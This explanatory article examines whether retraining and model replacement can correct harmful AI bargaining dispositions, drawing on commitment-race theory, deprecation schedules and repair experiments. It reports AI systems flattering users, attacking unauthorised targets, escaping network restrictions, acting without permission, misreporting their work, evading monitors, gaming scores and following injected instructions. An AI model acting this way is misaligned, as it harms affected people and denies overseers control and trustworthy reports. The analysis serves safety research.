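# Can AI bargaining behaviour be corrected later? The objection from retraining and model replacement

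## What does the objection say, and what is it an objection to?

The objection from retraining and model replacement responds to an argument in AI safety research that work on AI bargaining is urgent. Some researchers think that the way early AI systems bargain (how much they demand, whether they threaten, when they make binding commitments) could become fixed, and that systems with fixed, incompatible ways of bargaining could later end up in a catastrophic conflict. The objection is that developers retrain, patch and retire their models every few months, so these ways of bargaining don't have time to become fixed.

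The objection relies on both retraining and model replacement. A model here is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, its weights, which the developer sets by training it on data. Retraining changes the weights by further training, and a small, targeted round of it is called fine-tuning. In model replacement, the developer withdraws one model from service and runs another in its place, leaving the old weights unchanged.

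### Bargaining, commitment and lock-in

Bargaining here means any attempt to settle a dispute over resources or terms. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* follows the economist Thomas Schelling in defining it broadly enough to include lawsuits, algorithmic trading and diplomacy between national AI projects, as well as haggling over a price.

Suppose a seller would accept anything above £280,000 for his house and a buyer would pay up to £310,000. A sale at any price in between makes them £30,000 better off in total. If the seller opens high and concedes slowly in every deal he makes, that is his bargaining disposition, a stable tendency in how he bargains, though one he may lose. Now suppose he signs a contract with a friend under which he forfeits £50,000 if he sells for less than £305,000, and shows the contract to the buyer. He has made a credible commitment, which means he has bound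 his future conduct in a way that the other party has good reason to believe. The contract is his commitment device, an arrangement outside his own will that penalises him for breaking the promise. The buyer now does best to pay £305,000.

But suppose the buyer signed a similar contract the same morning, with a forfeit of £50,000 if she pays more than £285,000. Now no price works, because one of them would have to give up £50,000 to complete a sale that is worth £30,000 to the two of them combined, and the friends who hold the contracts have no reason to waive the money. This is lock-in, the point after which nobody can change a disposition or a commitment without an unacceptable loss.

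The AI version has the same parts. Two companies share a pool of computing capacity, and each uses a deployed agent to negotiate the split. A deployed agent is a model that runs with tools, memory and standing instructions and acts over time with little supervision. One agent has picked up from its training a tendency to refuse low offers. MacAskill and Davidson (2026), in *The importance of AI character*, would count this tendency as part of the agent's character, by which they mean a set of stable behavioural dispositions. They locate character in the standing instructions and output filters around a model as well as in its weights. The agent then makes a commitment by handing the negotiation to a small program that accepts nothing below 60% and letting the other side read the code. If the developer retrained the agent overnight, the program would still reject anything lower.

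*Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on failures of cooperation between powerful AIs, uses an analogy with human upbringing to explain where such tendencies might come from. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Western university students usually offer 42 to 48% on average, while Henrich and colleagues found average offers from 25 to 57% across fifteen small-scale societies. Two developers who work separately may likewise produce systems with different ideas of an acceptable offer. It is less clear whether people from different cultures bargain worse with each other. The article treats the evidence as weak because the studies do not separate the effects of clashing norms from those of distrust of strangers.

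### How early bindings could end in conflict

Such differences become dangerous when each side has bound itself to its own idea. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, explains why AI systems might rush to do so. His argument concerns agents that choose only by expected consequences and do not care whether their options result from somebody's earlier malice. Such an agent will threaten others whenever it expects them to give in without retaliating, and will itself give in to a credible threat unless it has enough reputation at stake. Among agents like this, whoever binds itself first does well, because the others adapt to the bindings already in place. In the game of Chicken, where two drivers head for each other and the one who swerves loses, the first to throw out the steering wheel wins. Each party gains by binding itself before the other, and so binds itself too early. Kokotajlo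 calls this a commitment race.

An agent binds itself too early if it does so before it has learned enough. The agents as a group would benefit from learning more about the world and each other before they do so, but each one alone benefits from binding itself sooner. Kokotajlo adds that "first" depends on which bindings an agent already knows about when it makes its own, not on clock time, so two bindings made years apart can clash as badly as two made in the same second.

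His example involves two artificial general intelligences, systems able to do most of what people can do. After a little thought about game theory, each alters itself so that it will resist and heavily punish anyone who bullies it. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Both are standard formulas for a fair split. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two parties' gains, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have hoped for.

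The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky formulas agree in symmetrical disputes but can differ a good deal in others. Suppose that A and B divide a stock of computing capacity. A's gain equals its share s. B can use no more than half the stock, so B's gain is 1 as long as A takes half or less, and 2(1 − s) once A takes more. Nash's formula picks the division with the greatest product of gains, which is s = ½. Kalai–Smorodinsky gives each side an equal fraction of its maximum gain, so s = 2(1 − s) and s = ⅔. If A reasons by Kalai–Smorodinsky and B by Nash, A asks for two thirds in good faith and B thinks A is bullying it. In Kokotajlo's story the two systems meet many years later and end up in an all-out war that neither can call off.

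He expects the problem to be worse among AIs than among people. An AI could make a devastating commitment just by altering its code, others would find that commitment easier to believe than a human vow, and some AIs that make threats will be hard to retaliate against. He responds to the suggestion that a clever system would foresee the disaster by arguing that the race pushes systems to commit before they know enough. He describes his claims as strong, vague and weakly held, and ends by saying he is not certain the problem is a big one.

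DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (Center on Long-Term Risk, April 2026) gives a simpler example. (A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how parties bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were.) Two AIs contest a resource, and each can bind a successor agent to demand 60% of it. Each AI needs time d to verify what the other has done. If they bind their successors less than d apart, each acts without knowing the other's choice. The successors then demand 120% of the resource between them, and neither can back down.

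An obvious fix is to make the demand revocable, so that an AI asks for 60% but drops the demand if it finds that the other side has made an incompatible one. DiGiovanni explains in a footnote why AIs may not accept this fix. If an AI is visibly ready to back down, the other side has a reason to demand more, so each AI may conclude that it does better with an unconditional demand. A developer who is prepared to retrain a system whenever it gets into a clash in effect makes that system's demands revocable, and an opponent who knows this may doubt the system's threats from the start (*Can an AI that may be retrained make a promise or threat that others believe?*).

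The example raises another problem for the objection, because the binding passes through a successor. Model replacement is supposed to remove an early disposition, but here it carries the disposition forward. The demand for 60% stays if the present AI shapes the successor, though it can disappear if a developer trains the successor afresh.

Developers can also bind a system's bargaining behaviour. The partial commitments in *A high-level model of AI bargaining* include norms of impartiality in an auditable model spec, the document in which a developer sets out how its model should behave. The Center on Long-Term Risk warns that a developer may also lock in a system's bargaining preferences by accident.

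A clash of demands need not destroy everything. A reader's comment under the same post on AI bargaining describes a graded rule. Each side commits to taking 51%, destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, and destroys a further half point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. If both sides follow the rule, each ends up with a share x, where x = 49 − ½(51 − x), so x = 47 and the clash destroys 6% of the resource. The rule limits the damage only if both sides adopted it, or something like it, before they clashed. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an April 2025 post about artificial superintelligence, first claimed to dissolve the problem altogether. Within days its author found a potentially fatal flaw, and then hoped only that the proposal stops a small overlap between demands from growing into a disaster.

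### The objection in six premises

Kokotajlo includes an anecdote that fits the objection better than it fits his own argument. As a toddler, a friend of his used to threaten her parents that she would hold her breath until they gave her candy. He asks the reader to imagine how badly things would have gone if she had been able to make arbitrary credible commitments. But she couldn't make them, and she grew up. People who trust in retraining see early AI systems similarly. They think the systems' bargaining may be foolish, but that someone can still correct it. Revisability here means the developer's practical power to change how a model behaves, or to replace it, before the behaviour does lasting harm.

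A web search found no full published statement of the objection, so this section reconstructs it. A passage in the Center on Long-Term Risk article comes close. It describes two laboratories that release early systems which interact badly. Neither laboratory has a theory of what went wrong, but both tinker with later releases until the systems get on, and the compatibility carries over to their more powerful successors. The author thinks the likelihood of this depends a lot on how fast and how continuously AI develops. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) do not include this possibility among their conditions in *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*. They consider two ways in which work on AI conflict could be redundant: the systems might always avoid costly conflict through their own abilities, or it might be enough to build AIs that try to do what their overseers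 want. (An overseer is a person or body entitled to check, correct, retrain or stop an AI system.) Repairing systems between releases would be a third way. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* also omits this possibility because, as its author acknowledges, the model does not represent the strategic choices of human developers.

Written out, the objection has six premises. After each comes the question on which it turns.

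1. The developer notices the disposition. A tendency to make threats has to show up in tests or in use before anyone can act on it. (*Would a bad bargaining disposition be noticed, and would the developer want to remove it?*)
2. The developer wants to change it. A hard bargainer may suit the developer's customers, or the developer. (The same question.)
3. The developer can change it, either by further training or by building a next model without it. (*How do developers change a model's behaviour, and how fast?*)
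4. The developer can apply the change to every running copy. (*Which copies and agents can the developer no longer change?*)
5. The developer does so before the disposition has had irreversible effects. (*What if the commitment is held outside the model?*, and again the question of how fast.)
6. The developer keeps the power to do all this. (*What if people lose control over retraining?*)

If all six hold, an early bargaining disposition does no lasting harm. The conclusion that work on AI bargaining can therefore wait needs a separate argument (*Does the chance to correct later mean the work can wait?*).

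The objection needs all of its premises to be true, so modest doubts about each add up. If six premises were independent and each had a 90% probability, the probability that all six were true would be only about 53%. The real premises are not independent, since a developer who tests carefully is also more likely to want a fix and to ship it promptly, which raises the joint probability. The premises can also hold in one setting and fail in another. Copies on strangers' computers may be impossible to correct, even if the objection holds for models that a developer runs on its own servers.

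Premise 5 requires the developer to notice the behaviour, decide on a change, retrain and roll out the result before the first irreversible effect. Frequent releases can shorten this process, but they don't delay the irreversible effect, and two programs that negotiate with each other might reach an irreversible step in less than a second.

### What exactly persists

In this debate, "persist" can refer to a disposition, a copy of a model, or a commitment, and retraining affects each differently. A disposition is a tendency that sits in a model's weights and in the instructions around it. Retraining is meant to change it directly, and premises 1 to 3 describe what that takes. Retraining produces a new set of weights, but copies of the model made earlier behave as before until someone replaces them. For an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights so that anyone can copy,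 run and alter it, that person may be unknown to the developer. Neither retraining nor replacing a model changes a commitment already made, such as a signed contract or a smart contract, which is a program on a blockchain that carries out its terms automatically and that its writers may have made impossible to change.

An agent's disposition, its copies and its contracts can each outlast the others. A developer may train the stubbornness out of an agent while the agent's earlier contract still binds the company that runs it. A copy may survive on a private machine and do no harm because nobody lets it negotiate. A disposition may outlast every copy of the model that first had it, if developers train later models on that model's output or with its help.

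### A neighbouring argument from competition

The closest published argument to the objection is one that MacAskill and Davidson raise against their own position. They think the character of AI systems will matter greatly for how the future goes, and their "core counterargument" is that present choices about character will make little difference because two other forces will override them. The first is competition. Companies need profit, satisfied users, public approval and the favour of governments, which may confine them to a narrow range of characters or push them to offer characters that users can customise. The second is instruction by human users. A user who dislikes how an AI behaves can tell it to behave otherwise, split the task into innocent-looking parts, rewrite its standing instructions or fine-tune it. MacAskill and Davidson give the example of a company deciding how to divide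 its computing power between making AI safe and making it more capable. An AI's advice might nudge the decision, but market forces and the leadership's priorities would matter far more.

Retraining plays only a small part in the argument from competition. Fine-tuning appears there as one of several tools people use to get their way, and the argument does not depend on a developer finding and correcting a fault. The difference matters to anyone who wants to use both arguments, because Premise 2 requires a developer who is free to want a gentler bargainer. If competition fixed the character of AI systems within a narrow range, and the market rewarded hard bargaining, the developer would have little such freedom, and the disposition would return with the next release. So for profitable dispositions, the stronger the argument from competition is, the weaker the objection from retraining becomes.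 Where bad bargaining loses customers, the two arguments support each other.

MacAskill and Davidson reply that the constraints on character are real but loose, and two of their reasons carry over to retraining. The first is that the market puts little pressure on behaviour in rare situations. They mention constitutional crises, and a high-stakes standoff between AI systems would be another such situation, which ordinary use would seldom bring to light. The second is that they expect early choices to leave traces through the data that companies collect for training, through employees who resist change, and through AIs that help to develop the next generation. DiGiovanni similarly suggests that future AIs' willingness to adopt safe Pareto improvements in bargaining may depend on the attitudes of earlier AIs and people towards decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally, even if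 nobody has locked those attitudes in. In such cases, developers would still have every power that the six premises give them, but no particular occasion to use it.

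## How do developers change a model's behaviour, and how fast?

A developer who finds a fault in a model can rewrite the model's instructions within hours, train a successor over weeks or months, or choose one of several options in between. The slower methods generally change more of the model. Developers often make a quick change to limit the damage while they work on a lasting one.

### Prompts, filters and monitors

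The quickest method is to edit the system prompt, the standing instructions that a service's operator places before every conversation. The weights stay the same, and the new text applies as soon as the operator deploys it. OpenAI did this in April 2025, after an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, made it sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and urged them towards impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the problem was clear by Sunday 27 April, and the company edited the prompt late that night. The edit reduced much of the harm, but OpenAI still went on to withdraw the update.

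Editing a prompt changes only the services whose prompts the developer writes. A company that builds its own product on a model sends its own instructions with each request through an API, an interface that lets outside software use the model. OpenAI stored reusable prompts for such customers, but it set 30 November 2026 as the feature's end date and told them to move the text into their own code. If a customer instructs an agent to bargain hard, OpenAI can't reword that instruction because it is in the customer's program.

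A model may also disregard its instructions. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra through simulated security exercises before its release. In some exercises, AISI explicitly told the model not to attack any target that wasn't on a list, but the model attacked unlisted simulated targets anyway, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*.

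Developers can also place a second program between the model and the outside world. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, GPT-6 Astra came with a monitor that checks an agent's work in some API requests and can stop a conversation for review. It runs asynchronously, so the agent keeps working during the check and may complete a harmful step before the monitor reacts. In October 2026 OpenAI added an optional gate, in which a model approves or refuses an agent's tool requests before they run. Such a gate could block a threatening message, whereas an asynchronous monitor might flag it after the other side has read it.

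Some of these controls depend on earlier training. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra so that the company can make the model's refusals more cautious for users it has flagged as potentially high-risk. After that training, OpenAI can adjust the model's behaviour towards a particular user without changing the weights again. A developer could in principle train a similar setting for how readily a model makes threats, but it would have to anticipate the need.

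Human reaction time limits all of these methods. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that on 20 September 2026 an OpenAI research model that was supposed to work offline found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. No customers depended on that run, so a similar decision about a public service could well take longer.

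### Going back to an earlier version

In a rollback, the developer puts an earlier set of weights back into service. GPT-4o is the best-documented case. OpenAI began releasing the faulty update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished on Friday. It watched usage and feedback over the weekend, edited the system prompt on Sunday night and began the rollback on Monday. The rollback took around 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new problems. Free users got the old version back first, and The Decoder (2025) reported on Tuesday 29 April that paying users would follow later that day. So OpenAI needed about two days to remove the fault from ChatGPT after recognising it, and the first users to receive the update had it for about five days.

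OpenAI believes that several training changes together caused the sycophancy by weakening the main reward signal that had kept it in check. One of these changes added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but none of the company's pre-release tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because its other tests looked good and a small trial group of users liked it. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the matter, OpenAI promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

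OpenAI could repair the model quickly because flattery shows up in ordinary conversations, which gave it evidence within days, and because it had an earlier version that it considered more balanced. A fault that appears only in rare disputes might go unnoticed for much longer (*Would a bad bargaining disposition be noticed, and would the developer want to remove it?*).

A rollback can't remove a fault that every earlier version shares. VentureBeat reported that an OpenAI employee had argued that the way the company trained GPT-4o made the model especially prone to sycophancy and to reinforcing delusions. If he was right, the rollback removed the worst of the behaviour and returned users to a milder form of it. A rollback also discards whatever the update improved. The faulty GPT-4o release, for example, included work on memory and fresher data.

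### Retraining

If no earlier version is good enough, the developer has to change the model's weights. OpenAI starts from a base model, which has already been through a long first round of training on text. It fine-tunes this model on ideal answers written by people and by other models. Then it applies reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover correctness, helpfulness, safety and popularity with users, among other things, and the balance between them shapes the model's behaviour. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness between May 2024 and May 2025, each involving new training of this sort.

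Companies seldom publish how long a single targeted repair takes, but recent experiments give some idea. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) described an AI agent that fine-tunes other models to reduce safety failures with very little human help. The agent reduced sycophancy, political bias and one type of jailbreak, a trick for getting a model to comply with a request it should refuse. In August 2026, a larger study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner), tested whether AI agents could do the whole job of devising and testing a repair. Both studies came from Anthropic's fellowship programme.

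They chose ten failures that researchers already know how to measure:

- sycophancy, here caving in to a user's mistaken belief
- compliance with jailbreaks
- obeying instructions hidden in the data that the model processes
- power seeking
- deception
- making claims that a source does not support
- social bias
- violations of privacy
- reward hacking, or exploiting a proxy for the goal instead of doing what the user wants
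- concealing uncertainty

Five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent would read a survey of earlier research, propose a training method, write it up as a short paper, and then train a small open-weight model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the result. The agents could see and build on each other's scores and code.

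The score needs some explanation because it affects what the study can tell us about bargaining. For each benchmark (a standard set of test questions), Chen and colleagues calculated the share of the possible improvement that the training achieved:

closed fraction = (score after training − score before) ÷ (best possible score − score before)

A model that rises from 0.6 to 0.8 on a benchmark with a maximum of 1 has closed half the gap to a perfect score. Three to five benchmarks measured each failure, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the closed fractions. With fractions of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1, the ordinary average is about 0.57 but the geometric mean is 0.4, so an agent gains little by doing well on two tests and neglecting a third. Chen and colleagues hid one further benchmark from the agents and also used Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents scenarios to provoke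 bad behaviour in another. They rejected any method that clearly reduced the model's general abilities.

The leading method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures, and the methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, covering seven of the failures. On all seven, the agents' best method outperformed the best human idea, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human ideas 20%. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy attempts. Chen and colleagues confirmed that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, usually by re-running an unchanged method to get a better score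 by chance.

Another experiment in the study was closer to what a developer would do. A Claude Sonnet 5 agent worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that hadn't yet had most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. The agent had to reduce all ten failures together, and it could create training data but not change the training method. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the model scored 65% on the Petri audit, compared with 72% for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. The best attempt used only about 2,400 training examples. It therefore seems reasonable to expect a first repair within days for faults that someone can measure.

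None of the ten failures is a bargaining behaviour. Power seeking and deception come closest, but a model can make rigid demands or carry out threats without deceiving anyone. Chen and colleagues point out that their agents have nothing to work towards where no benchmark exists. A single benchmark wouldn't be enough, since methods the agents tuned on one benchmark did not generalise. To use this approach on a bargaining fault, a developer would first have to build and check several different tests.

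The developer would also have to decide what counts as a perfect score, because the formula for the closed fraction depends on one. For jailbreaks the answer is fairly obvious, since the model should never help with the harmful request. A developer might settle on something similar for threats. It is harder to decide how much an agent should demand. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky formulas gave different answers to the same dispute in the previous section, and an agent trained to accept everything would leave its owner open to exploitation. Two developers could each repair their systems efficiently but train them towards incompatible ideas of fairness.

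Retraining can also have side effects. In the main experiment, the models' scores for following precise instructions fell for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. These drops were within the margin of error, but the check would have missed most losses below about 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues also note that repairing one failure can worsen another, and that they didn't test whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. A developer might therefore have to repeat a repair with each major release.

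### Building a new model

A developer can also correct a fault in the next model, and this process can stop a release. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but on 28 September 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that the company had shelved it after internal tests. The model sometimes carried on with a task without asking permission, used outside tools when it was unsafe to do so, and misreported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that "there's a trade-off" in anything to do with safety and alignment (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

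GPT-6.1 Astra had improved at finishing difficult tasks, but there was a trade-off between persistence and restraint. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports Jain's view that it is hard to get an agent to push through obstacles and still stay within its permitted scope. A bargaining agent presents a similar problem, because its owner wants it to keep going when the other side refuses a first offer, but training that rewards persistence could also make it less willing to back down.

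According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, OpenAI planned to keep the same base model, investigate the cause of the problem and use reinforcement learning to reward the right behaviour. A "new model" may therefore have much in common with the one it replaces. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after the report of the cancellation. For part of that time, it had stopped training its most capable systems because of the incident on 20 September, and it resumed only after cutting off the models' internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The pause delayed ordinary development and would presumably have delayed any repair that required training. If developers slow down for safety reasons, as OpenAI and Anthropic have both proposed, they may also take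 longer to replace a faulty model.

The new release didn't solve everything. In its system card, the safety report that accompanies a release, OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra performs much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but is more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reports on its work. The blogger thezvi quotes this passage in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, along with OpenAI's finding that the new model is better at evading some forms of monitoring. Honest reporting was one of the areas where GPT-6.1 Astra had fallen short.

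An earlier change of model shows how much results can depend on the test. After its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI built a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised targets when its task is difficult or impossible. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. AISI found the opposite trend in its own simulations. GPT-6 Astra completed an unauthorised supply-chain attack, which means planting malicious code in software that others rely on, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI had switched off OpenAI's standard safeguards and warned that the model may have realised it was in a simulation. The two results can both be accurate because they come from different situations, so a developer who trains a model not to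 make threats in one kind of negotiation should be careful about assuming that it won't make them in another.

Developers may not know exactly why a new model is better. After a series of cybersecurity incidents with its own models, Anthropic could not identify a single cause. It found that the models' biased reasoning had decreased from one production model to the next, and it suspects that updated training environments were responsible. This resembles the Center on Long-Term Risk's scenario of laboratories that tinker without a theory. Such tinkering can work, but it gives less assurance about situations that haven't yet come up, and Anthropic's tests before release had not detected the fault.

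### Withdrawing the old model

Developers usually run several versions of a model side by side, and releasing a better one doesn't remove the old one. The table gives the dates for two model lines, taken from the companies' own pages. Most model names include the version's approximate release date.

| Model | Date in the name | Left ChatGPT | Notice of API retirement | API retirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
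| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 13 February 2026 | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 |
| GPT-5.1 | 13 November 2025 | 11 March 2026 | 1 October 2026 | 1 April 2027 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 14 May 2025 | n/a | 14 April 2026 | 15 June 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | n/a | 5 June 2026 | 5 August 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 November 2025 | n/a | 23 November 2026 | 22 January 2027 |

These versions stay in service through the API for between 12 and 17 months. Developers do release new models every few months, as the objection claims, but they don't withdraw the old ones that quickly. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists five newer Opus models, with earliest retirement dates from 5 February to 22 September 2027. The spacing of these dates suggests a new Opus model about every two months. In early December 2026 Anthropic was offering all five as well as Opus 4.5, so customers could choose between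 six Opus versions.

OpenAI's retirements can also be partial. OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT after about four months but is keeping it in the API for another year. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, but business customers could use it in their own customised assistants until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. The API versions of GPT-4o are due to shut down on 14 January 2027. GPT-5.5, which launched on 23 April 2026 (OpenAI, *Introducing GPT‑5.5*, 2026), had no API shutdown date as of November.

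In ChatGPT, OpenAI moves users to newer models automatically, as it did with existing conversations and customised assistants when it retired GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* offers large organisations older models for a limited transition period. API customers have more control. Some call a fixed version by its dated name because they have tested their software with it and don't want its behaviour to change. Others call a general name, and OpenAI decides which version answers. OpenAI pointed one such name, chat-latest, to a new version four times between 28 May and 7 October 2026.

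Corrections take longest to reach customers on fixed versions. Anthropic gives them at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model. OpenAI promises at least six months for its generally available models and three for specialised variants, unless safety or compliance requires a faster timetable. Customers' fine-tuned versions on OpenAI's platform shut down together with the model they come from. But OpenAI may let some developers pay for dedicated capacity and continue to use a model after its official shutdown. Amazon and Google also run Claude models on their own platforms and set their own retirement dates (*Which copies and agents can the developer no longer change?*).

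Users sometimes object, as GPT-4o's devoted followers did when they formed a movement to keep it available. The OpenAI employee in VentureBeat's report saw that movement as evidence of the problem, because the model had become so good at catering to people's preferences that they fought its retirement. OpenAI retired the model anyway. Tech Digest reported that only 0.1% of daily users still chose GPT-4o by the time the company announced the date in January 2026, so the case is a weak test of how a developer would act against a model that many people were using and paying for. Customers whose agents win better deals by bargaining hard would also have a financial reason to protest, which GPT-4o's admirers mostly lacked.

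Anthropic has also committed to preserving the weights of its retired models, and it hopes to make old models publicly available again at some point. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* gives the reasons. Retiring a model has downsides for users who value it and for research, and it may pose risks to AI safety and to the welfare of the models themselves. Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full process, which includes an interview about its own retirement. Preservation is compatible with the objection as long as the developer controls access to the weights, because a stored model doesn't negotiate with anyone. It also supports the objection in one respect, since a developer can only roll back to a version it has kept.

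### From discovery to the last hosted copy

Suppose a developer serves a model only from its own systems and discovers on the evening of 1 March that the model makes threats in long negotiations. That night it adds an instruction against threats to the system prompt of its chat service, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Earlier versions have the same fault, so a rollback would not help. The developer starts an automated search for a repair. Assuming it already has good tests for threats, the search takes 60 hours, like the one on Claude Opus 4.8, and ends on the morning of 4 March. Testing the result takes a week, which is a guess, and the rollout takes one more day. By 12 March, users of the chat service and API customers who call the model by its general name are using the repaired version.

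API customers pinned to the old version are still using the model that makes threats. If the developer gives them 60 days' notice on 12 March that it will retire that version, the last copy stops running on 11 May. With six months' notice, it stops on 12 September. The repair takes 11 days, and the notice period adds another 60 or 184.

Those notice periods are a commercial choice. A developer that considers the fault dangerous can shorten them, as OpenAI's policy expressly allows, or block requests to the old version immediately. It can also put a filter in front of the old version in the meantime. The strongest point in favour of the objection is that nothing technical prevents a developer from changing every copy on its own machines. Premise 4, that the developer can apply a change to every running copy, holds for models the developer runs itself if it is willing to inconvenience its customers.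 Premise 3, that it can change the disposition, is well supported for faults it can measure, though the published evidence does not yet cover bargaining.

Premise 5, which requires the correction to come before any irreversible effect, is harder to satisfy. In the example, the model had been making threats for an unknown period before 1 March, and the old version could stay in use for months afterwards. Shutting it down would end the threats but would not cancel any contracts that customers' agents had already signed.

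## Would a bad bargaining disposition be noticed, and would the developer want to remove it?

The repairs that Chen and colleagues automated all began with a fault that somebody could already measure. A developer can repair a bargaining fault in the same way only if someone sees it, recognises it as a fault and thinks it worth fixing. The first two premises of the objection assume that this happens, but the evidence for them is much better for everyday haggling than for a dangerous standoff.

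### Everyday deals and rare disputes

If a retailer's AI agent for buying stock keeps walking away from reasonable offers, the shelves empty, the retailer complains, and the developer hears about it within weeks. Thousands of such customers give the developer plenty of evidence about how its model bargains. But a standoff between two agents over something vital to both owners might happen once in a model's time in service, or never. The developer may retire the model without learning how it would have behaved in one, and then train the next model in much the same way.

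MacAskill and Davidson argue that this lack of pressure may let a developer make small design changes that benefit society greatly, with almost no loss of competitiveness or user satisfaction. For instance, a developer could train its agents to consult a person before issuing an ultimatum, and few customers would notice. But few would notice if the developer did nothing, either, so it would receive no complaints and lose no sales. Improving an AI's conduct in rare disputes therefore depends on someone at the company thinking of it without being prompted by the market.

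### A disadvantage that users did not notice

Users can overlook a lot even in small deals. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market that the company ran among its staff in December 2025. Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to sell and buy, and Anthropic turned the answers into instructions for each person's agent. Each person had $100 to spend. The agents posted listings, made offers and closed deals in Slack without asking their owners for approval. In the run whose trades people carried out, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

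Anthropic ran the same market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's most capable model at the time. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. People with Opus completed about two more deals on average than people with Haiku. Among the 161 items that sold in at least two runs, an Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are substantial, since the median price was $12. An Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

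Participants rated the fairness of each deal from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning balanced. Deals made by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals made by Haiku averaged 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily arise by chance.

Users could see GPT-4o's flattery, but a person whose agent sells a bike for $38 cannot see that another agent would have got $65, so complaints and satisfaction scores would not reveal the problem. Anthropic found the gap by repeating the same market with different models. Any developer can make this comparison before a release, so this part of the evidence favours the objection. However, the participants were a self-selected group of colleagues, and Anthropic did not make the market especially competitive or adversarial.

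Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 are two sizes of the same generation, so the experiment can't show whether replacing a model with its successor changes how it bargains.

### What changes from one version to the next

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, did compare successive versions. They built a simulated market in which one set of agents bought meals or building work for customers and another set represented the businesses. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, all of them invented. Each buying agent had to get the most for its customer, according to this formula:

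gain = value × fit − price

The fit is 1 if the order includes everything the customer asked for and 0 if anything is missing. Bansal and colleagues set the value at twice the average price of the items. If a meal costs $10 on average, a customer who pays $10 gains $10 if the meal is right and loses $10 if it is wrong.

Some businesses in the simulation tried to manipulate the buyers with false awards, invented reviews, scare stories about competitors or text disguised as instructions to the AI. GPT-4o was vulnerable to several of these tricks, and the disguised instructions often diverted all of its payments to the dishonest business. GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model, resisted most of them. So a newer model can be harder to manipulate when bargaining than the one before it.

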